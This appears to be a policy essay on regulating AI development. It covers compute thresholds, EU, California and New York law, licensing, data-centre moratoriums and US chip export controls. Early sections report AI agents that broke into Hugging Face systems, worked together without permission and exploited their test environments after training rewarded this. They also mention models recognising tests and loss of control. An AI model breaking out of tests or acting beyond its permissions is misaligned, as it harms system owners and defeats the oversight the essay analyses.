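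Laws on use are hard to apply to such cases. Computer-crime statutes generally require that a person intended to break in, and here the agents chose the method themselves. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but only after the damage was done. Regulators may not hear of an incident that harms nobody outside the company. Constantin writes that Europe's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the unreleased model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question, and Kwon and Casper warn that a company could do a lot of operational work under a research exemption.

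Supporters of use rules can reasonably reply that testing an agent on a live network is a use. Under Howard's definition, a developer puts a model to use when it connects the model to a system that can act. A law could therefore require anyone who does so to isolate the test, watch it in real time and report escapes, without limiting what anyone may train. The AI Security Institute adopted similar safeguards for itself. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of its work.

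This reply still has two problems. First, such a rule would apply mainly to AI developers and their laboratories, so in practice it would restrict development, whatever lawmakers called it. Second, secure testing does not remove the cause of the behaviour. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Better sandboxes would contain agents trained this way, but developers would have to change the training to stop rewarding the behaviour.

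### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use their best models internally for AI research. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, progress could accelerate, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each step may be lawful and harm nobody, so a law on harmful use would not prohibit any of them.

Kwon and Casper add that a company's internal use of AI today helps determine which products exist next year and how soon they arrive. When a released product goes wrong, customers and journalists notice, and the company often improves it. Nobody outside the company can notice problems with an internal system in this way, and Charnock and colleagues find little guidance on what companies should disclose about such systems.

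The evidence so far is mixed on how much AI can contribute to its own development. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, but the model had improved the process that produces its successors. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, which is harder. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones.

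These results are compatible, because AI research includes both work that can be tested quickly, such as making a program run faster, and work that can't, such as choosing a promising question. Suppose AI makes half of the work on a project ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 55% of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed would only double. If AI could do 90% of the work at ten times the speed, research would go more than five times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on how much of the work is hard to automate, and on whether that share is shrinking. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would help show whether it is shrinking.

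Their main reply doesn't depend on those results. They say that even if AI research accelerates, people and institutions will still take time to adopt what it produces. This argument is convincing for benefits such as new medicines, which need trials, factories and doctors. It is less convincing for attacks, since the agents at Hugging Face did not have to wait for any institution to change its procedures.

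In 2023, Howard raised a different worry about the same feedback loop. Companies with full access to the best models can build new ones faster than anyone else, so a few could pull ahead of all competitors. Howard saw this as a reason to avoid licences, which would strengthen those companies further. But the feedback loop comes from companies using their own models internally, so regulating only harmful uses would leave it in place.

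### Loss of human control

In the most serious version of the risk, an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Laws give people and companies reasons to behave. They can make an operator more careful, but a fine does not deter a system acting against its operator's wishes.

Nothing in the Hugging Face incident went that far, and OpenAI shut down and quarantined the model. But the incident did include some of the ingredients, such as agents that worked together without permission and a company that was slow to understand what they were doing. The inquiry was also limited. Three outside researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. They had to leave much of the reading to one of OpenAI's own models, which had taken part in the activity, and they had no access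 to the unreleased model that ran most of the agents. Oversight may also get harder, because the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

People who favour rules on use give two answers. Howard argued that "we have time", citing a 2023 analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then makes that estimate a poor basis for policy. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but they don't rely on slow progress in capabilities.

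They answer that safety should never depend on the model alone. Their layers of defence include alignment (making a model share its developers' aims), secure networks, limited permissions and institutions that can cope with failures. An agent without the password to a power station can do less harm there, whatever its goals. This approach is sensible under any forecast. The disagreement is about how capable a system can become before such barriers stop working. In 2026, agents got through a leading AI company's barriers, though the company had missed several warnings and more careful staff might have stopped them.

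### Too many uses to list

Some laws on AI use depend on a list of uses, and general-purpose models quickly gain uses that aren't on it. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that regulating such models use by use is a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the more extreme risks, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Europe's experience gives this some support, since lawmakers left "nudification" off the original list of banned practices and added it only after the harm was widespread.

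The difficulty affects rules on models just as much. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who tests a model before release would have to foresee every harmful task, every tool and every setting, and some of the tools may not exist yet. The commentary proposes continuous checks on systems in real use, much as governments supervise drivers and doctors throughout their careers.

A law can also forbid an outcome instead of listing prohibited uses. Lawmakers can ban fraud without predicting every way to commit it. Such laws handle new uses well if someone can identify the harm and the person responsible, and if society can accept waiting until the harm has happened. Society can tolerate the first few frauds committed with a new tool, but not the first engineered epidemic.

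### Where use law is enough

Laws on AI use are most likely to be enough for harms with a known victim, an identifiable wrongdoer and a realistic remedy, such as discriminatory hiring, fake reviews, careless medical software and most fraud. Limiting development would be a clumsy way to prevent these harms, since the same models have so many legitimate uses. Laws on use may also be enough for intimate images made without consent when a company provides the service, but much less so when people run the model at home.

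Laws on AI use can't protect a developer's model weights from theft or recall a model after open release. They also don't correct training that teaches agents to break out of their tests. They could govern the tests if lawmakers counted testing as use and closed the exemption for research. The case for giving developers some duty to address these risks is strong even if AI progresses slowly, because the evidence comes from systems that companies have already built.

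Whether such laws are enough is harder to judge for self-accelerating research and loss of human control, because informed people dispute the relevant forecasts. If most research is hard to automate and ordinary security keeps pace, laws on AI use and resilience measures may be enough. If not, a government that waits for a clear offence could act too late.

Governments could place duties on AI developers without basing them on a model's mathematics or a list of uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the largest developers as companies, the way governments supervise banks and insurers. A supervisor could then examine a developer's security, internal testing and research practices together, before there is a product to misuse.

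## How can AI development be regulated without stopping it?

Most rules on AI developers let a company build a model if the company meets certain conditions. The lightest condition is publishing information, and the heaviest is getting the government's approval before training or release. Between these, lawmakers can require security measures, tests and outside audits, or make developers pay for harm.

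### From disclosure to liability

A disclosure law requires developers to publish how they look for serious risks in their models, what they will do if they find them, and what their tests showed. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them honestly. But regulators and employees can hold the company to its public promises. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that Anthropic backed disclosure first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. The company had also learned from its own voluntary safety policy that rigid lists of requirements become outdated. Amodei warns that minor items can take up 95% of the compliance work while the list omits some of the biggest risks.

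Regulators can also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, usually within days. Aviation regulators use such reports to find a faulty part before it causes a second crash. The difficulty for AI is defining an incident. A broad definition would overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, and a narrow one would leave out near misses.

A security duty requires developers to protect their model weights from theft. They can limit how many employees may copy the weights, pay outsiders to attempt a break-in, and restrict how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy a one-terabyte model. Developers already have a commercial reason to guard their models, but they don't bear all the harm if a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital.

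Lawmakers can also name the dangers that developers must test for. Amodei proposes requiring tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that a model lacks one. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If it answers a billion requests a day, it could still fail up to 300,000 times a day, even if the trials closely resembled real use.

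In an outside audit, someone other than the developer runs the tests or checks that the developer kept its promises. Auditors need more time and access than the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had. They also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that soon failed. A regulator can reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself or by barring those that are too lenient.

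Liability lets developers choose their own precautions but makes them pay if their carelessness hurts someone. This suits a fast-changing field, since a company usually knows more about its models than a regulator does. But courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology with few settled practices. And because no company could pay for the worst disasters, liability works better with compulsory insurance. American nuclear operators, for instance, must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident.

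### Compute thresholds

Few lawmakers want to impose all of this on a university that trains a small model, so they need a way to decide which models count. Most have chosen training compute. For the neural networks behind today's chatbots, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, in effect, the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

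A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would be roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024. Training it would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶, so its developer would have extra duties in the EU but none under California's main AI law. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 15 weeks to train the model.

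Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a law can apply before the model exists. Inspectors can check records of chips and electricity use. The amount of compute also doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test, which matters because the model might recognise that it is being tested. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

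But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers find more efficient methods. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the ones used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet it rivalled GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

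Post-training can add a lot of ability for very little compute. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples of 10,000 tokens each takes 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original run. California and New York count later fine-tuning towards their thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), but such a small amount barely changes the total.

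Distillation can keep a capable model far below the threshold. A student model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens written by a much stronger teacher, needs 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's figure. The student may pick up much of the teacher's skill, but the formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A training threshold also doesn't account for any ability a reasoning model gains from running longer.

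European law provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it isn't dangerous enough to need the extra duties, and the European Commission can impose those duties on a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its number of users. California's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

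### Thresholds based on the company

Lawmakers can also regulate companies above a certain size, as the Carnegie Endowment has proposed. New York has moved partly in this direction. The original text of its RAISE Act covered developers based on the cost of compute, but lawmakers agreed to use annual revenue above $500 million instead, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). California uses the same revenue figure for its strictest duties.

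Revenue is easy to check, but it can lag far behind capability. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. A company that gives away its models may earn little from them. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover such developers sooner, but a regulator would have to decide what counts as AI research at a company that also makes phones or runs a search engine.

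California and New York combine the two methods. Their laws apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and they impose heavier duties on those with more revenue. This spares small laboratories, but it also spares a rich company that builds a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Developers that offer such models in the EU must keep technical documents, inform companies that build on the models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these requirements. The Act presumes that a model above the compute threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must reduce the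 risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights and test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply.

The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses but kept this chapter's timetable. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

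The EU has started to use these powers but, as far as is publicly known, only to ask questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) also describes an open letter whose signatories urge EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories point out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used.

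Checking these declarations will take staff. Days before the new powers began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU was also slow to hear about the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

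### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also protects employees who report serious risks, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

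*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind this law. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. According to the report, in November 2026 California was just beginning to implement the law and still had to decide which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. It is unclear whether the attorney general has sought any fines.

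The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the break-in to California. The law is meant to collect evidence, but this definition could exclude some of the most informative cases.

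California has since begun to prepare for outside checks. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws help create a profession of AI auditors, but they leave open whether every frontier developer must hire one.

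Newsom's officials proposed such a requirement in November, along with baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet binding. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

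The proposals go beyond a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard for whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by that date, publish and follow a safety framework, and help pay for the state's oversight. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

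New York has given the job to two new teams. An office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration and incident reports, and a unit under the attorney general will pursue violations. Both are still small. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general's unit was still recruiting in November. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*).

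### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Companies that favour this want one set of rules instead of up to fifty. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable law, so overriding the states could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

An early attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't cancel a state law.

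Since then, members of Congress have tried to combine pre-emption with federal duties. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

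Those audits would go further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the draft could raise the standard at first. But states could not pass stricter rules on development for three years, and developers now release several generations of models in that time. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senators from both parties began negotiating a stronger bill. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run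 the safety tests.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may change what a federal bill contains. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states may exceed. Companies would then still face different rules in different states, but a state could act on a risk that Congress had missed.

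### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, unlike the laws in force in California and New York, the developer has to wait for permission. Amodei now supports a limited version. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for the four dangers, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. To guard against abuse, officials could act only on those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

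Anthropic's support for a rule that could block its own products is significant. But it already runs many of the required tests, so the rule might burden it less than it would a new competitor. The rule would also allow models to be blocked only at release, which is too late to stop an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's proposals on security and incident reporting would address some of that problem.

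Amodei's main comparison is with aircraft. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design after the manufacturer uses calculations, ground tests and flights to show that it meets detailed safety standards. The FAA also approves the production line, and each aircraft needs its own certificate. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model. An aircraft also keeps its approved design unless the maker applies to change it, whereas developers update models often and customers connect them to new tools.

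Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private inspectors. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, because they know the aircraft best. This arrangement contributed to the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX with flawed flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Independent firms testing AI would have weaker ties to developers than Boeing's employees had to Boeing, but they could face similar pressure if developers chose and paid them.

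Drug regulation relies less on theory. Regulators approve medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show their effects. Companies start with laboratory and animal studies, then give the drug to a few dozen people, and later to hundreds or thousands. AI developers could likewise release a model to a small group and widen access as evidence accumulates, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

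The comparison with drug approval has limits. A trial tests a drug against a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Amodei puts the typical time a drug spends in the regulatory process at seven to eight years. A model held back that long would be obsolete, and its developers would probably have used it internally in the meantime.

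Nuclear licensing starts before construction, as American power companies have traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Inspectors know where the reactor is and can count its fuel, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model to another building in hours. Engineers can also estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but they have no equivalent figures for AI. Amodei thinks the most powerful AI systems may one day resemble nuclear materials that people could turn into weapons, and may then need stricter rules than aircraft.

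A permit to train would be the closest equivalent to a permit to build a reactor. None of the laws described here requires one. Since the model would not exist yet, officials could judge only the developer's plans, such as its security, the size of the training run, and the test results that would lead it to stop training. They could approve training in stages and require new tests each time the computing power used reached a set amount. This would catch some dangers before a company used the model internally, but a delay in approval could leave thousands of expensive chips idle.

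Any licensing agency also has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public will blame it for a disaster caused by a model it approved, but few people will notice if it delays a useful one. In the US, developers might also challenge a licence requirement as a restriction on free speech. These problems are easier to accept if the agency reviews only a few very capable models a year and must decide by a deadline, but it would then need enough expert staff to finish its tests in time.

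## Can limits be set on where AI is developed?

Data centres and chips are easier to regulate than training runs, because officials can inspect a building or count a shipment, but to license a training run they must judge a model that does not exist yet. Governments already use data centres and chips to control where companies develop AI, mostly for reasons other than the dangers of particular models. New York has paused large data centres to protect its power grid, and the US withholds its best chips from China to keep its lead. Some researchers propose addressing those dangers directly by confining the most advanced work to one international laboratory.

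### New York pauses large data centres

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order pausing state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts of electricity or more. It was the first statewide moratorium of this kind in the US. Hochul described the pause as lasting about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service completes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The order exempts some facilities, including those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

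Hochul said that data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills" and deplete natural resources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). By May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid. More than 8 of those gigawatts joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The state's record electricity demand is about 34 gigawatts.

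In June the state legislature passed a stricter bill, for a one-year moratorium that would start at 20 MW (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). Business groups thought even Hochul's version could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*, 2026). The property news site Bisnow put the value of the halted projects at $10 billion (*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026).

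Hochul's reasons had nothing to do with dangerous models, but the 50 MW threshold covers sites large enough to train one. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a 50 MW site can run about 35,000 of them. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could train a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1 in about a month.

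### Local opposition

Cities and counties began refusing data centres before New York did. In August 2025, St. Charles in Missouri halted applications for a year after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply their drinking water. Several counties in Georgia adopted shorter pauses that year. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion worth of US projects that opponents had blocked and another $46 billion worth that they had delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

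State lawmakers have also filed more than 300 bills related to data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, though these bills would not necessarily stop data centres from being built. In a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, about 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, and almost as many said they would oppose one.

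A moratorium is a blunt way to keep electricity bills down, because it stops projects that would cover their own costs as well as those that would not. In March 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio. In July 2025, regulators replaced the pause with a tariff that requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. Requests to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the earlier requests had evidently been speculative, and some of the 12 gigawatts requested in New York probably are too.

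### Do moratoriums slow AI or move it?

Training is one of the easiest kinds of computing to move. A bank's trading system must be close to the exchange, but a training run can take place anywhere with enough power, chips and cooling. The developer can then send the finished weights to customers anywhere.

Singapore's experience suggests that much of the work moves elsewhere when one place restricts it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of its electricity and land, and it began accepting a limited number again in 2022. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which had almost no data centres in 2021 and was the fastest-growing market in South-East Asia by 2024. The pause protected Singapore's grid but did not reduce construction in the region as a whole. Chinese AI companies later rented many of the chips in Johor, which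 made the area important to American export controls.

New York's order alone is unlikely to slow AI development much. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion that year, mostly on AI infrastructure. The $10 billion of halted projects in New York is less than 2% of that, and the developers would have spent it over several years. Suppose the order cut the country's AI computing capacity by 1% for a year by delaying some projects and moving others. If capacity doubles every year, the country would make up the difference in about five days.

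Many moratoriums together could slow AI development more than one alone. Developers choose sites where they can get power soon, so each refusal sends them to a place with a longer wait for a grid connection or a weaker grid. If the states with the most spare power also refused, the delays would add up, and companies would build more abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Few other data-centre proposals are meant to slow the technology.

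Even a national moratorium on new data centres would leave existing ones running. It would also treat a site that trains a model to find software flaws the same as one that stores family photographs.

### How the US controls chip exports

Export controls are more selective, because they apply to particular chips and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and has tightened them several times. The controls cover chips made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory can't freely ship them to China.

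An exporter first works out whether its chip is powerful enough to need a licence. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. The exporter then checks who will receive the chip. A licence may be necessary even for a delivery outside China if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered there (BIS, 2026). Finally, officials review the application under a policy that determines whether they start by presuming refusal.

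This policy can change quickly. In January 2026, BIS went from presumptively refusing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to reviewing them case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include a sufficient supply of the chips in the US, independent testing there, and safeguards on who may use them remotely. The more powerful Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

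### Renting chips in other countries

Until recently, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them. A data-centre company in Malaysia would buy the hardware, and the Chinese customer would send its data and training software over the internet, then bring the trained model back to China without the chips ever going there. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports did not apply to such access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House has passed a bill he wrote to close this gap.

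The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) observes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies came to dominate this rental market in South-East Asia. Some of the business may also have hidden illegal exports. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and in November 2026 the Treasury secretary was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company.

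BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, whether at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

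The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the US are exempt.

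Based on the chips' scores, the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Garcia Herrero calls this low, since it covers almost any AI data centre. At the speed assumed above, 760 H100s would take nearly four years to train a model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, so a developer staying below the limit could not compete by training models that large. But it could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites, although splitting one training run between them would be slow and difficult.

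BIS restricted access to chips but dropped a rule on models. The Biden administration had planned to control the export of some model weights as part of a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration never enforced that system, and the November rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights. American controls therefore limit where a Chinese company can train a model much more than where a finished American model can be exported.

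### Have export controls slowed Chinese developers?

The clearest sign that the controls matter comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, a rival, missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until 2027.

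These forecasts came from people close to the companies within days of the rule, so they are little evidence yet of its actual effect. Z.AI's model was also late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the US government and American AI companies. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

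Developers also seem able to work around a shortage of chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to sell legally in China under the 2022 rules. Z.AI says a new design lets its latest model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output for training. The chip rule alone can't prevent a developer from training a small student model of the kind described earlier, because one with 30 billion parameters would need only about five weeks on 760 H100s.

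Smuggling weakens the controls further. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. This wide range shows how little anyone knows about where the chips go after the first sale.

The new rule has had an immediate effect on business in South-East Asia. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, but projects that rely on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). The hourly price of renting a B300 fell by 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres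 in Asia are trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers.

If they succeed, the rule will change who trains on those chips without reducing the amount of training. An American developer could use them to build a more dangerous model than the Chinese developer would have. The policy's purpose is to preserve an American lead, so this would not make it a failure, but that lead may or may not make the world safer.

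Export controls could still help with one safety problem. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and defenders have only a few months to prepare before such models catch up with closed ones at hacking. If a Chinese company released a new open model every six months, each four months behind the frontier at release, its latest model would be seven months behind on average. If export controls lengthened the interval to a year and nothing else changed, the average would be ten months. Hospitals and software companies would have about three more months to repair the flaws that new models can find.

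### New chip limits in Congress

Congress is close to making parts of the controls harder for a president to relax. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act concerns tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

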